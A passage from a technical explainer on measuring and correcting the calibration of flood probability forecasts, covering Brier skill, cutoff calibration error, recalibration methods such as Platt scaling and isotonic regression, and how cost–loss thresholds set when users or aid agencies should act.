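| Resolution | 0.0065 | 0 | 0.0065 |
| Uncertainty | 0.0393 | 0.0393 | 0.0393 |
| Brier score | 0.0346 | 0.0393 | 0.0329 |
| Skill | 12% | 0% | 16% |

The invented forecaster now ranks above the constant one, which is the right order for most purposes. Overforecasting lowers its skill by about 4 percentage points, but even the corrected forecasts would have a skill of only 16%. Most of the floods followed low forecasts, and adjusting the probabilities can't fix that without better information about which days are dangerous. The forecasts of 70% and 90% are the most valuable, supplying 76% of the resolution, but they are also the worst calibrated and account for 95% of the reliability penalty.

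A low Brier score is easy to get on a river that seldom floods. A score of 0.0346 is only modestly better than the 0.0393 from a constant forecast of the base rate, and on a river that floods on 0.5% of days, a constant forecast would get 0.005. Skill, the improvement over that constant forecast, is therefore more informative than the raw score, provided the base rate comes from the same river and season. If the base rate is pooled across a wet river and a dry one, a forecaster can appear more skilled just by knowing which river is which.

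Lane warns that splitting the Brier score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty is of little use if every forecast has a different value. Each forecast then forms its own group, with an observed frequency of 0% or 100%. Resolution equals uncertainty, so the two cancel and the reliability term equals the whole Brier score. Models with continuous output need their forecasts binned or rounded before the split is informative.

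Even a better Brier score doesn't mean better decisions for everybody. *U-Calibration* (2023) proves that optimizing forecasts for a single score, such as the Brier score, cannot guarantee good results for all users when the forecaster doesn't know what each user stands to lose. The invented forecasts have positive Brier skill and are considerably better than no forecast at a threshold of 10%, but they are worse than no forecast at 70%.

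### Cutoff calibration error

Most people who use a flood probability care whether it is above some level, and few have a separate plan for 73% and 74%. Rossellini and colleagues built cutoff calibration error around this observation. It is

max over ranges I of | (1/N) Σ (y − p) |,

where N is the number of forecasts in the whole record, p is a forecast, y is its outcome (1 or 0), and the sum covers only the forecasts that fall in the range I. In other words, take a range such as 70% and above, compare the number of floods with the number expected, and divide the difference by N. The cutoff error is the largest result for any range.

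In the invented example, the forecasts of 70% or more add up to 18.5 expected floods, but 12 occurred. That difference of 6.5 divided by 1,000 is 0.0065. The difference is largest for forecasts of 30% or more, where 26 floods were expected and 18 occurred, so the cutoff error is 0.008. It equals the ECE here because none of the forecasts were too low. If neighbouring forecasts had erred in opposite directions, the cutoff error would be smaller than the ECE.

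Dry days dilute this measure too, because N counts them all. Dividing by the share of forecasts in the range corrects for this. Forecasts of 70% or more are 2.5% of the record, and 0.0065 divided by 0.025 is 0.26, so these forecasts were 26 percentage points too high on average. They averaged 74%, and floods followed 48% of them. Adding 1,000 dry-season days to the record would halve both the 0.0065 and the 0.025, and the gap would still be 26 points.

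Rossellini and colleagues prove that someone who acts whenever the forecast exceeds a threshold loses at most twice the cutoff error, compared with the best rule that never switches from acting to waiting as the forecast rises. For the invented forecaster this limit is 0.016, looser than the ECE's 0.008. The cutoff error is more useful when forecasts take continuous values. A range of values contains many forecasts even if no exact value recurs, so the error can be estimated from a record. The paper's formal margin of error for that estimate has to hold for every possible forecaster, so with 1,000 independent forecasts and 95% confidence it is about 0.71 either way, too wide to be useful. Resampling whole storms would give a more practical margin, though without the same guarantee.

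The restriction to threshold rules is reasonable for floods, because nobody would evacuate at a 40% flood probability and stay put at 80%. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) shows that a closely related error is large whenever the worst loss under such rules is large, and vice versa. A large error therefore means that some threshold user would lose out. The paper extends the idea to more complicated rules by checking several separate ranges of probabilities together.

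Even with the restriction, the measure seems able to detect overconfidence, although Bairaktari and colleagues object that it captures only a general upward or downward bias. Moving overconfident forecasts back towards the base rate keeps them in the same order, so the restriction allows it, and a range containing only the high forecasts would reveal the error. Their objection applies better to a model whose errors switch direction many times between neighbouring probabilities. Such a model would have a low cutoff error and a high ECE, though that pattern is unlikely on a real river.

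### Distance from calibration

*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) defines another measure of miscalibration, the smallest average absolute change in the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. This distance is never larger than the ECE. Błasiok and colleagues wanted a measure that changes little when the forecasts change little, because the ECE can jump after a small change in the forecasts.

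In Hartline and colleagues' example, a forecaster gives a 50.01% chance of rain on half of the days, and it never rains on them. On the other half the forecast is 49.99%, and it always rains. Changing every forecast to 50% would make them calibrated, so their distance from calibration is only 0.01 percentage points, while the ECE is about 50 points. Someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is 50% or more carries it on every dry day and leaves it at home on every wet one. If these were flood forecasts, officials who evacuated people at the same threshold would do so only when no flood came, even though the distance is close to zero.

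The example is artificial, but the same weakness appeared in less extreme conditions. Rossellini and colleagues ran 100 simulations of a decision with a 35% threshold, using forecasts that matched the true probabilities to varying degrees. Losses were small when ECE and cutoff error were low, but their relation to distance from calibration was noisy and sometimes negligible. Hartline and colleagues show that adding a little random noise to the forecasts can fix cases like the umbrella one, although the resulting ECE may grow with the square root of the distance from calibration. The noise could also give two neighbours with identical flood risks different published probabilities, which a flood service would have trouble explaining.

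Using a few widely spaced probabilities offers some protection against having a large ECE when the distance from calibration is practically zero. The probabilities in the invented example are at least eight percentage points apart, so a result from Rossellini and colleagues implies that their distance from calibration is at least 7% of their ECE.

Distance from calibration is also harder to measure than Rossellini and colleagues suggest by calling it testable. Qiao (2026), in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance*, proves that calculating it exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large problem. Estimating it from a sample takes more data as the number of distinct situations the forecaster can face increases, and for a flood model that number is enormous. A related measure, smooth calibration error, avoids both problems. But it allows the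 weight on each forecast's error to change only gradually with the forecast probability, so it too can miss errors that matter for decisions that switch abruptly at a threshold.

### What to report for a flood system

The most useful figure to report is the signed gap for forecasts at or above each probability that prompts someone to act. The report should give the number of forecasts, floods and separate storms behind each gap. It should also show how many floods occurred without a high forecast and whether the forecasts were more accurate than always forecasting the base rate. For the invented forecaster and a user who acts at 70%, the report could look like this.

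| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Forecasts of 70% or more | 25, averaging 74% |
| Floods that followed them | 12, or 48% |
| Gap | 26 points too high |
| Floods after forecasts below 70% | 29 of 41 |
| Brier skill against the base rate | 12% |
| Reliability, resolution, uncertainty | 0.0018, 0.0065, 0.0393 |
| ECE, and its average for calibrated forecasts | 0.008, 0.009 |

If the days were independent, the 95% range for the flood frequency after forecasts of 70% or more would be roughly 30–67%, which excludes the average forecast of 74%. The range would be wider if some of the days shared a storm. A system whose users act at different thresholds needs the first four rows for each threshold, because the same forecasts can be harmless to users who act at 10% but mislead those who act at 70%.

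The signed gaps should also appear separately for each lead time and flood size, and for regions or seasons where the causes of flooding differ. Groups with only a few high forecasts should show raw counts, such as "three floods after five forecasts", because a percentage would look more precise than it is. If the system uses machine learning, at least one test should cover floods and places absent from its training data. Distance from calibration can be left to researchers comparing models, because a low value does not guarantee that forecasts are reliable at the fixed threshold where someone acts.

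## Correcting miscalibrated flood probabilities

Recalibration adjusts forecast probabilities using a rule learned from past forecasts and outcomes. For example, if floods have followed only 45% of a forecaster's 70% forecasts, the rule would change the next 70% forecast to 45%. Software can fit such a rule in seconds, but the available record usually limits where it can be applied. A rule learned from ordinary floods may not hold for a bigger flood, another river or a newer version of the forecasting model.

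### Why raw probabilities go wrong

An ensemble with too little spread gives probabilities that are too close to 0% or 100%. Suppose a river floods at 22 metres, and the ensemble's forecasts average 22.5 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If the forecasts follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, 84% of them exceed 22 metres. But if the errors in past average forecasts had a standard deviation of 1 metre, the probability should be 69%. On a day when the average forecast is 21.5 metres, the narrow ensemble gives 16% when the probability should be 31%.

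Bias moves all the probabilities in one direction. If the forecast levels are also 0.3 metres too high on average, the 69% should be 58%. The cause may be the river model or its rainfall input, and the bias can change with the weather. ECMWF (2026) found that its weather model tends to forecast far too much rain when the air near the ground is dry, and too little when it is very moist. A single adjustment for all days would not fully correct either error.

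Machine-learning models can also overestimate flood probabilities because floods are far more common in their training data than on the real river. Developers often create this imbalance deliberately by discarding most of the days without floods (undersampling) or by adding copies of floods or artificial ones (oversampling). They do this because, on a river that floods on 4% of days, a model can be right 96% of the time by never forecasting a flood.

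### Restoring the true base rate

Undersampling has an exact correction, provided the developer kept every flood and chose the dry days at random. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, give the formula, which Dal Pozzolo and colleagues derived from Bayes' rule:

p = sq / (1 − q + sq).

Here q is the model's probability, s is the share of dry days that the developer kept, and p is the corrected probability. Suppose a developer trains a model on the invented record of 1,000 days and 41 floods, keeping all the floods but only 41 of the 959 dry days. Then s is 41/959, or 0.043. If the model gives a 70% chance of a flood, the corrected probability is

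(0.043 × 0.70) / (0.30 + 0.043 × 0.70) = 0.09, or 9%.

The formula corrects a model probability of 50% to 4.1%, the true base rate, because 50% was the base rate in the training data. For the corrected probability to reach 70%, the model would have to give 98%. The correction is this large because discarding dry days from the training data multiplied the odds of a flood (floods divided by dry days) by 23, and the formula divides the model's odds by 23 to undo this.

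The formula removes only the distortion from sampling, so other model errors remain. It also fails for SMOTE, a popular method that creates artificial cases by interpolating between similar real ones. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) points out that SMOTE changes what the rare cases look like as well as how common they are.

Liu tested these methods on five general-purpose datasets. On the most unbalanced dataset, which had 70 negative cases for every positive one, undersampling raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the training set having only about 50 cases, because another model trained on a balanced sample of that size did just as badly. But that sample had the same distorted base rate, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. SMOTE did much less damage, raising the average ECE over all five datasets from 0.052 to 0.061. Recalibration then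 reduced it to between 0.021 and 0.025. But Liu didn't recalibrate the models trained on the original data, so the test doesn't show that SMOTE followed by recalibration is better than recalibration alone.

*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the method, is less optimistic that recalibration can correct the miscalibration caused by rebalancing. It cites simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which models trained without rebalancing were always at least as well calibrated as those trained with it, and recalibration could not always fix the rebalanced models. For floods, the simplest approach is to train on all the days and, if the model seldom gives high probabilities, issue alerts at a lower one.

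### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

When the cause of the error is unknown, the forecaster can learn a correction directly from past forecasts and outcomes. Platt scaling does this with an S-shaped curve:

1. Collect forecasts and outcomes from days that nobody used to build the model.
2. Find the values of a and b in log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bq that make the observed outcomes most likely, where q is the original forecast and p is the corrected one.
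3. Use the fitted curve to convert each new forecast.

Platt designed the method for support vector machines, whose scores can be any number, and it can work poorly on forecasts that are already probabilities. Phelps and colleagues prove that the method cannot properly correct a model that has learned an undersampled record perfectly. Replacing q on the right-hand side with its log odds, log(q / (1 − q)), solves this problem. When b = 1 and a = log s, the new version is the same as the base-rate formula.

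Isotonic regression, which can produce a reliability diagram without anyone having to choose bins, can also correct forecasts. The forecaster finds each new forecast on the fitted curve and issues the corresponding frequency as the corrected probability. The following table shows the results of applying the three methods to the invented record of 1,000 forecasts.

| Original forecast | Forecasts | Platt scaling | Platt scaling with log odds | Isotonic regression |
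|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 900 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2% |
| 10% | 50 | 4% | 8% | 10% |
| 30% | 25 | 10% | 19% | 24% |
| 70% | 20 | 49% | 47% | 45% |
| 90% | 5 | 74% | 72% | 60% |

The original version of Platt scaling lowers the 10% forecasts to 4%, although they were already right, because its curve is the wrong shape for this record. The log-odds version fits better. Isotonic regression reproduces the observed frequencies exactly, but it lowers 90% to 60% on the basis of only five forecasts. Even if the true frequency were 60%, floods would follow all five forecasts 8% of the time, and isotonic regression would then raise 90% to 100%. Similarly, it gives 0% to any low forecasts that no flood has followed yet.

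Platt scaling estimates only two numbers and uses every forecast, so it is the safer choice for a small record if its curve is about the right shape. Isotonic regression suits a large record when the shape of the error is unknown. Phelps and colleagues recommend a compromise between the two, a flexible smooth curve fitted to the log odds, which performed well in their simulations. However, they fitted it to at least 100,000 cases, in which even the rarest event occurred about 220 times, and few river records contain that many floods.

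Isotonic regression has the stronger theoretical support for someone who acts when the flood probability is above a threshold. Rossellini and colleagues prove that, with enough independent forecasts, it brings cutoff calibration error close to zero however miscalibrated the original forecasts were. This limits the loss from acting on the corrected forecasts at face value. With 95% confidence, the error is at most about 35/√n, where n is the number of past forecasts. For 1,000 forecasts this bound is 1.1, which gives no information because the error cannot exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.05 takes about 500,000 forecasts. The actual error will usually be much smaller than this worst-case bound.

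Platt scaling lacks the calibration guarantee that isotonic regression has. Rossellini and colleagues give an example with forecasts of 0%, 25%, 50% and 100% in which the corrected forecasts remain miscalibrated even with unlimited data. They also propose a modified version of Platt scaling that has the same kind of guarantee.

### Correcting the whole ensemble

Statistical post-processing can correct the ensemble's forecast of the river level before anyone turns it into a flood probability. A common method has three steps:

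1. For each past forecast, record the ensemble's average, its spread and the level the river reached.
2. Estimate how far the average tends to be from the observed level, and how the size of the error depends on the spread.
3. For a new forecast, shift the average, adjust the spread and calculate the probability of exceeding the flood level.

In the river example, this means lowering the average by 0.3 metres and increasing the standard deviation to 1 metre, which reduces the uncorrected flood probability of 84% to 58%. The method needs an archive of ensemble forecasts and gauge readings, but it uses every day's river level, including days without a flood. Its weak point is the assumed distribution, because a curve that fits ordinary levels well may be badly wrong for the highest ones.

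Rainfall needs different treatment because it is often zero and varies greatly over short distances. ECMWF's experimental ecPoint system sorts each ensemble member's forecast into one of about 1,400 weather types by conditions such as wind speed and atmospheric instability. It then multiplies the forecast rain by a set of factors learned from past forecasts of that type, which gives a range of amounts that a rain gauge placed at random in the grid square might record.

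More detailed corrections can help where simple ones fail. Kurki and colleagues first corrected their neural network's rain forecasts with temperature scaling, which uses a single number to adjust how extreme all the probabilities are. The average gap between forecast probability and observed frequency stayed at about 8 percentage points. A second network, which identified forecasts likely to be wrong and made only those less extreme, reduced the gap to 6 points. They trained it on 110,000 radar maps, so the method isn't an option for a single river with a few dozen floods.

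### What an order-preserving correction cannot add

Suppose the hypothetical forecaster states 45% instead of 70%, and 60% instead of 90%. On the same record, the ECE falls from 0.008 to 0.0015, and the only remaining gap between forecast and observed frequency is at 30%. But the 25 highest forecasts still fall on the same days, so an official who prepared on those days would be prepared for the same floods as before and miss the same ones.

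The ROC area measures this ability to separate floods from dry days. It is the chance that a randomly chosen flood day had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen dry day, with ties counting as half. For the invented forecasts it is 75% both before and after the correction, because the correction changes the numbers but not their order. If isotonic regression merges two groups, the ROC area can fall slightly. Fitting a correction also requires data that could otherwise train the models. Liu set aside 30% of the training cases for it.

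A correction can improve the ranking of days if it uses information besides the forecast. In the earlier hypothetical example, 70% forecasts were too low in winter and too high in summer. A rule based only on the forecast would leave them unchanged, but a rule that also used the season would raise the winter forecasts and lower the summer ones. ecPoint can use weather types in the same way.

The corrected probabilities are also uncertain. If the days were independent, nine floods in 20 forecasts would be consistent with a true flood frequency of 23% to 68%, and three floods in five forecasts with a frequency of 15% to 95%. The forecaster should therefore test the correction on later storms before relying on it.

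### The Colorado State University system

Colorado State University's Machine Learning Probabilities system, which produces first-guess maps for the Excessive Rainfall Outlook, corrects a weather model by learning what happened after the model's past forecasts. It relies on reforecasts of past dates, which come from an unchanging model, according to *Improving probabilistic forecasts of high-impact weather with the CSU-Machine Learning Probabilities system*. If the model always produces too little rain in a certain kind of storm, the system can learn that excessive rain often follows forecasts of that kind of storm.

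*From Random Forests to Flood Forecasts* (Schumacher, Hill and colleagues, 2021) describes a system whose training data combine about ten years of reforecasts from a US global ensemble with records of excessive rainfall. For each place, the inputs are the ensemble's median values for rainfall, moisture, pressure, temperature, wind and instability, there and at surrounding grid points, every three or six hours through the day. The system trains a separate random forest for each of eight regions of the United States. It then applies the forests to the latest ensemble forecast and smooths the probabilities across regional boundaries.

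The developers changed the system almost every year after forecasters tried it in an annual experiment. In 2017, its probabilities were too high in New Mexico because the rainfall data used for training there often contained isolated extreme values that rarely coincided with flash floods. The probabilities seemed too low in parts of the Midwest and Southeast. For 2018, the developers added flash flood reports to the training record, which reduced the New Mexico problem but made probabilities too high across much of the country. They raised the rainfall thresholds in some regions for 2019 and made further adjustments for 2020.

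Schumacher and colleagues compared the 2020 version with the official outlook, using a record that combined rainfall with reports and gauge readings of floods. Excessive rain generally occurred in the system's risk areas as often as their categories specified, whereas the outlook's areas were too small in every category below High. For the second day, the system's Brier skill was 0.078 and the outlook's was 0.062, both modest improvements on a forecast based on the usual frequency for the place and time of year. Their ROC areas were 0.817 and 0.753. The system also had higher skill on the third day, but human forecasters did better on the first.

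The comparison somewhat favours the system. The record included events outside the outlook's official definition, and the choice of record considerably affects this system's results. The developers had also adjusted the 2020 version after seeing how earlier versions performed during part of the test period. The two sets of forecasts were not fully independent either, because the official forecasters began consulting the system in 2019. They have since tended to draw larger risk areas, partly because the system is well calibrated.

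In the Southwest, the Rockies and the northern Great Plains, the 2017 version had the highest skill, although forecasters had objected to its high probabilities there. Schumacher and colleagues suspect that the record used for testing has some of the same faults as the one used for training.

### Floods and conditions outside the record

Corrections are hardest to learn for the rare, large floods that matter most. A 30-year river record has a 74% chance of containing no 100-year flood, and without any such floods in the record, isotonic regression cannot estimate how often they occur.

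Esperson and Trotta (2026) show in *Machine-learned forecasting and post-processing* that a correction can weaken an extreme forecast. They tested an Australian system called RainForests, which uses decision trees to turn a single rainfall forecast into probabilities for 26 rainfall amounts. In July 2025, more than 200 mm of rain fell in 24 hours on parts of the New South Wales coast. RainForests drastically reduced the average rainfall forecast for the event, and the uncorrected forecasts were closer to satellite observations. Its training data covered only seven months and contained few comparable days.

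One such event doesn't prove that the correction was wrong. Forecasts of extreme rain are often too high, so a good correction should lower them on average and will look bad whenever the extreme rain arrives. But the case shows why forecasters should see the raw forecast beside the corrected one when the raw value is near or above the highest in the training data.

Pooling data from many rivers provides more examples of rare floods. A hundred rivers with 30 years of data each have about 30 "100-year floods" between them, though a few large storms may account for most of these. Water levels need a common scale, such as one based on each river's own 20-year level, because 5 metres may be normal on one river and disastrous on another. Esperson and Trotta pooled forecasts across lead times of one to ten days, which gave each of their models ten times as much data and improved the forecasts at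 every lead time except the longest. However, this kind of pooling doesn't add new extreme storms, because the ten forecasts for a given day are all of the same weather.

An ungauged river has no recorded outcomes, so forecasters have to learn a correction for it by pooling data from gauged rivers with similar size, slope, soil and climate. To test this, an analyst can leave out one gauged river at a time, learn the correction from the others and check it on the river left out. The test will probably overstate how well the correction works on ungauged rivers if the gauged ones are larger or less prone to flash floods. Colorado State's experience in New Mexico and the Midwest also shows the risk of pooling places where the model's errors differ.

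Upgrading a weather model can immediately make an existing correction wrong. On 12 May 2026, ECMWF introduced a new version of its model that classifies some rain from convection (rising warm air) as large-scale rain. High values of the convective share of rainfall, a key input to the ecPoint correction, became much less common. ECMWF therefore rebuilt the correction, raising the minimum number of past cases for each weather type from about 200 to 2,000.

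Some upgrades have less effect. Colorado State's system kept running when the US ensemble changed in 2020, and Schumacher and colleagues saw no substantial change in its forecasts, though their formal test included only three weeks of forecasts from the new version. The team later retrained the system on the new ensemble's reforecasts for 2003 to 2013. Hill and Schumacher (2024) reported in *Medium-range Forecasts of Excessive Rainfall with the CSU-MLP* that two retrained versions gave probabilities that were too low at nearly every level. A system that was well calibrated in one test can therefore need correcting again after retraining.

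Reforecasts solve much of the problem caused by model upgrades because they provide years of forecasts from the new model at once. They take a lot of computing, so they often have fewer ensemble members than live forecasts. The new US set has only five, so its raw probabilities come in steps of 20 percentage points. Reforecasts also reflect the climate, land use and flood defences of past years, which may differ from today's.

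Climate change may require a new correction. Suppose the invented river's base rate doubles from 4.1% to 8.2%. If the weather and river models already capture the wetter conditions, they will issue high forecasts more often, and floods may still follow 45% of the 70% forecasts. But if the forecasts before floods and before days without floods have the same distributions as before, the odds of a flood roughly double at every forecast level, and floods will follow 63% of the 70% forecasts. Distinguishing 45% from 63% with reasonable confidence takes about 60 independent forecasts of 70%, which the invented forecaster usually takes about eight years to issue. Regular rechecking is essential, but on one river it may detect the change only after several floods.

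| Approach | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling sites | Rare floods and ungauged rivers | Errors may differ between rivers, and one storm can affect many of them |
| Reforecasts | Model upgrades | They reflect past conditions and are expensive |
| Regular rechecking | Gradual changes in climate, rivers or models | It is slow when floods are rare |

These approaches work best together. A flood service could run reforecasts before each upgrade, pool them over similar rivers to fit the correction, and recheck the correction each year against new floods. If recent results differ from older ones by more than chance would explain, the service could reasonably give recent years more weight, although this makes the effective record smaller.

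### When to withhold a precise number

A forecaster should not publish a precise probability if the correction isn't based on comparable past cases. This applies to a flood larger than any in the pooled record, an ungauged river unlike the gauged ones, and a new model that nobody has run on past dates. The forecaster can still usefully report that, for example, 35 of 50 model runs exceed the flood level, as long as they explain that this isn't a tested 70% chance.

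If there are some comparable cases but not many, a range is better than a single probability. For the invented forecasts of 70% or more, if the days were independent, the record would justify saying "a flood is about as likely as not, with a chance of roughly 30% to 67%". There would be too few cases to reliably distinguish a 45% chance on one day from a 60% chance on the next.

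## Choosing the probability at which to act

In UCAR's example, one person starts preparing for a flood at a probability of 20% and another waits for 80%, and both can be right. The cost–loss rule gives each person's action threshold, the probability above which acting has a lower expected cost than waiting. The threshold depends on what acting costs and how much damage it would prevent.

### The cost–loss rule

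Suppose acting costs C whether or not a flood comes, and prevents a loss of L if one does. Someone who acts pays C for certain. Someone who waits loses L with probability p, an average of pL. Acting is cheaper when C is less than pL, so the rule is to act when

p > C/L.

If sandbags and labour cost £200 and would prevent £1,000 of damage, the threshold is 20%.

The rule is older than computer forecasting. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces it to Anders Ångström's 1922 paper on weather warnings and cites work from 1966 onwards by Allan Murphy, the meteorologist who later led the survey in Eugene. ECMWF researchers took up the cost–loss model in the late 1990s, when many users found the scores for ensemble forecasts hard to understand, according to the centre's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*.

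Nothing in the rule favours 70%. That threshold suits only someone whose protection costs 70% of the loss it prevents. If L is 10, this person pays 7 to act, so a false alarm wastes 7, while failing to act before a flood costs only 3 more than acting would have. Few people would consider a needless preparation more than twice as bad as an unprepared flood. A 50% threshold, which can feel neutral, means that the two mistakes are equally costly. (Rossellini and colleagues' threshold τ is C/L with L set to 1.)

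Published estimates of C/L are mostly far lower. Richardson lists 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02–0.05 for orchards, 0.01–0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. None of these concerns floods, but in every case the probability threshold for acting would be 12.5% or lower.

### Two users of the same forecasts

Two people use the invented record of 1,000 forecasts and 41 floods. Each would lose 10 in a flood if unprepared and nothing if prepared. Preparing costs the first person 2 and the second 6. Both assume the stated probabilities are correct.

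| | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting | 2 | 6 |
| Action threshold | 20% | 60% |
| Days on which the user acts | 50 | 25 |
| Total cost of acting | 100 | 150 |
| Floods without preparation | 23 | 29 |
| Loss from those floods | 230 | 290 |
| Total | 330 | 440 |
| Total if the user never acts | 410 | 410 |

The forecasts save the first user 80 but cost the second user 30. That 30 comes entirely from the 70% forecasts. Acting on all 20 of them costs the second user 120 but prevents a loss of only 90, because only nine floods follow. Acting on the five 90% forecasts costs 30 and prevents a loss of 30, because three floods follow.

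Replacing each stated probability with its observed frequency changes the 70% forecasts to 45%, below the second user's 60% threshold, and the 90% forecasts to 60%, where acting and waiting cost that user the same. The second user's total returns to 410. The first user's total stays at 330 because the corrected forecasts of 24%, 45% and 60% are still above that user's 20% threshold.

The correction doesn't help the first user, because miscalibration changes a decision only when the stated and true probabilities fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If the observed frequencies in the invented record are the true probabilities, the errors change decisions only for people with thresholds between 24% and 30% or between 45% and 90%.

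### Relative economic value

The saving of 80 is hard to judge without knowing how much a perfect forecast would have saved. Relative economic value makes that comparison:

V = (cost without forecasts − cost with the forecasts) / (cost without forecasts − cost with perfect forecasts).

The cost without forecasts is the cost of always acting or of never acting, whichever is lower. A value of 100% means the forecasts are as useful as perfect ones, 0% means they save nothing, and a negative value means the user would do better to ignore them.

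With perfect forecasts, the first user would act only before the 41 floods and pay 82. The value of the invented forecasts to this user is (410 − 330) / (410 − 82), or 24%. The second user would pay 246 with perfect forecasts, so the value is (410 − 440) / (410 − 246), or −18%. The next table adds three users, all with L = 10.

| Cost of acting | Threshold | Total with stated forecasts | Value | Total with corrected forecasts |
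|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 230 | 46% | 230 |
| 2 | 20% | 330 | 24% | 330 |
| 4 | 40% | 390 | 8% | 390 |
| 6 | 60% | 440 | −18% | 410 |
| 8 | 80% | 420 | −12% | 410 |

Forecasts of a rare event are worth most to people whose protection costs little compared with the loss it prevents. Richardson shows that the value of a fixed set of warnings peaks for a user whose C/L equals the base rate. The peak value is the share of floods with a warning minus the share of dry days with a false alarm. In the invented record, warning whenever the forecast probability is 10% or more gives warnings for 56% of the floods and false alarms on 8% of the dry days, so the value peaks at 48% for a user whose C/L is 4.1%, the base rate.

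The invented forecasts have a Brier skill score of 12%. This score equals the combined saving of users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, as a share of what perfect forecasts would save them. If most real users have thresholds below 20%, as Richardson's examples suggest, the score understates how useful the forecasts are to them.

A yes-or-no forecast makes everyone act at the same threshold. Richardson tested five-day forecasts of this kind for at least 1 mm of rain, across the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. Their value reached about 40% for users with a C/L near 0.3, but they had no value for users whose C/L was below 0.2 or above 0.6. ECMWF's ensemble probabilities were worth more to every user, provided each one chose a suitable threshold.

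### Flood warnings on the White Cart Water

*Estimating the benefits of single value and probability forecasting for flood warning* (Verkade and Werner, 2011) applied this method to the White Cart Water, a small river that floods homes in southern Glasgow. The river rises within about three hours of rain, and the Scottish Environment Protection Agency has to warn residents at least three hours ahead. Verkade and Werner reran the agency's model to produce four forecasts for each day from April 1996 to February 2007. They turned each predicted water level into a flood probability with a statistical correction fitted to the previous five years.

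This produced 15,872 forecasts for three hours ahead, and the river was above flood level in 15 of those cases. The values below come from putting their counts into their formula.

| Warn at or above | Floods caught, of 15 | False alarms | Value if C/L is 0.1 | Value if C/L is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 17 | 87% | −164% |
| 20% | 13 | 7 | 81% | −22% |
| 50% | 11 | 5 | 70% | −4% |
| 60% | 8 | 2 | 52% | 22% |
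| 70% | 6 | 2 | 39% | 9% |
| 90% | 3 | 1 | 19% | 4% |

The ordinary forecast of a single water level correctly predicted six floods and gave two false alarms, the same results as warning at a 70% probability. A resident with cheap protection would have got less than half as much value from that forecast as from warnings at 10%. But warnings at 10% would have been very costly for someone with a C/L of 0.7. Verkade and Werner therefore question a proposal from the official review of England's 2007 floods to consider warning the public at lower probabilities, because this would not suit every user.

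One paper concluded that probability forecasts reduced costs more than single-value forecasts at every lead time and for every user. This result partly reflects the study's design, which gave each user the threshold that turned out best over the test period. The paper acknowledges that a single-value system might bring the same benefit by warning at a water level slightly below flood stage. The comparison is therefore better evidence for letting users choose their own threshold than for any particular way of producing the forecast.

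They also did not check whether the probabilities were calibrated. The counts allow a rough test, in which floods followed six of the eight forecasts of 70% or more. This is encouraging, but eight forecasts are too few to establish much, and some may be for the same flood. The model also used rainfall measured afterwards, so real forecasts would have been less accurate.

The financial gains were small. Expected flood damage was £394,695 a year, and perfect warnings three hours ahead would have cut it by £10,566, before counting the cost of responding. Five hours' warning would have cut it by £44,782, because residents could save more of their belongings. With single-value forecasts, five-hour warnings were best for people with a C/L up to about 0.8, despite being less accurate than one-hour warnings. Above that, false alarms were so expensive that one-hour warnings were better.

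### Triggers fixed in advance for aid

Aid organisations have usually paid for relief after a flood, partly because donors dislike spending money on a disaster that may not happen. Forecast-based financing, also called anticipatory action, avoids an argument when a forecast arrives by agreeing in advance on the forecast that triggers action, the action itself and the funding. The approach is now common. Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026) counts 146 activations in 54 countries, for all kinds of hazard, with almost $120 million released.

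*Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015) sets out the method for the Red Cross. It adds an extra cost, D, to the cost–loss rule for acting in vain, such as returning supplies to a warehouse or losing people's trust. The threshold then becomes (C + D) / (L + D). For the first invented user, an extra cost of 2 per false alarm would raise the threshold from 20% to 33%.

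Practitioners often think instead about the share of actions taken in vain. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues cite a survey of British emergency responders, who said they could do little more than raise awareness if floods followed fewer than 70% of alerts. In one set of case studies, forecasters issued advisories, the lowest level of alert, at a 10% chance of extreme rain, and floods followed only nine of the 36 advisories.

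A user can stay within a limit on acting in vain, however, and still act at too low a probability. The first invented user breaks even if 80% of actions are in vain. Acting on every forecast of 10% or more would meet that limit, with 77 of the 100 actions in vain, but it would cost 380, compared with 330 for acting at 20% or more. Acting on the 10% forecasts loses money, and the average hides this because actions on the higher forecasts are in vain less often. The user therefore needs to check whether acting on each group of forecasts near the trigger is worthwhile.

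*Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2016) describes an early test in Uganda. Red Cross disaster managers there considered what would happen if they acted successfully, acted in vain or failed to act before a flood, then estimated how many times out of ten they would be willing to act in vain. They settled on about half the time for three actions: distributing water containers and purification tablets, digging drainage trenches, and moving food to higher ground. They dropped evacuation because about a quarter of them would not accept acting in vain at all.

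The team tested triggers on forecasts from the Global Flood Awareness System, using 2,014 days of readings from the only river gauge in the area. They counted an action as successful if a flood came within the next 30 days, since a family could still use the tablets. They then resampled the record in 60-day blocks to estimate the risk that more than half of all actions would be in vain. This risk was 24% for a trigger of 30%, 19% for 50% and 18% for 70%.

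Raising the trigger from 30% to 70% therefore did little to prevent wasted action. It would also tend to miss more floods, which a limit on acting in vain does not account for. The record was too short to show whether the forecasts were calibrated. The managers' tolerance of 50% was also uncertain because, as Coughlan de Perez and colleagues point out, people often answer "50%" when they mean that they don't know. A later analysis, described on PreventionWeb, used 21 years of past forecasts to help the Uganda Red Cross choose triggers and lead times.

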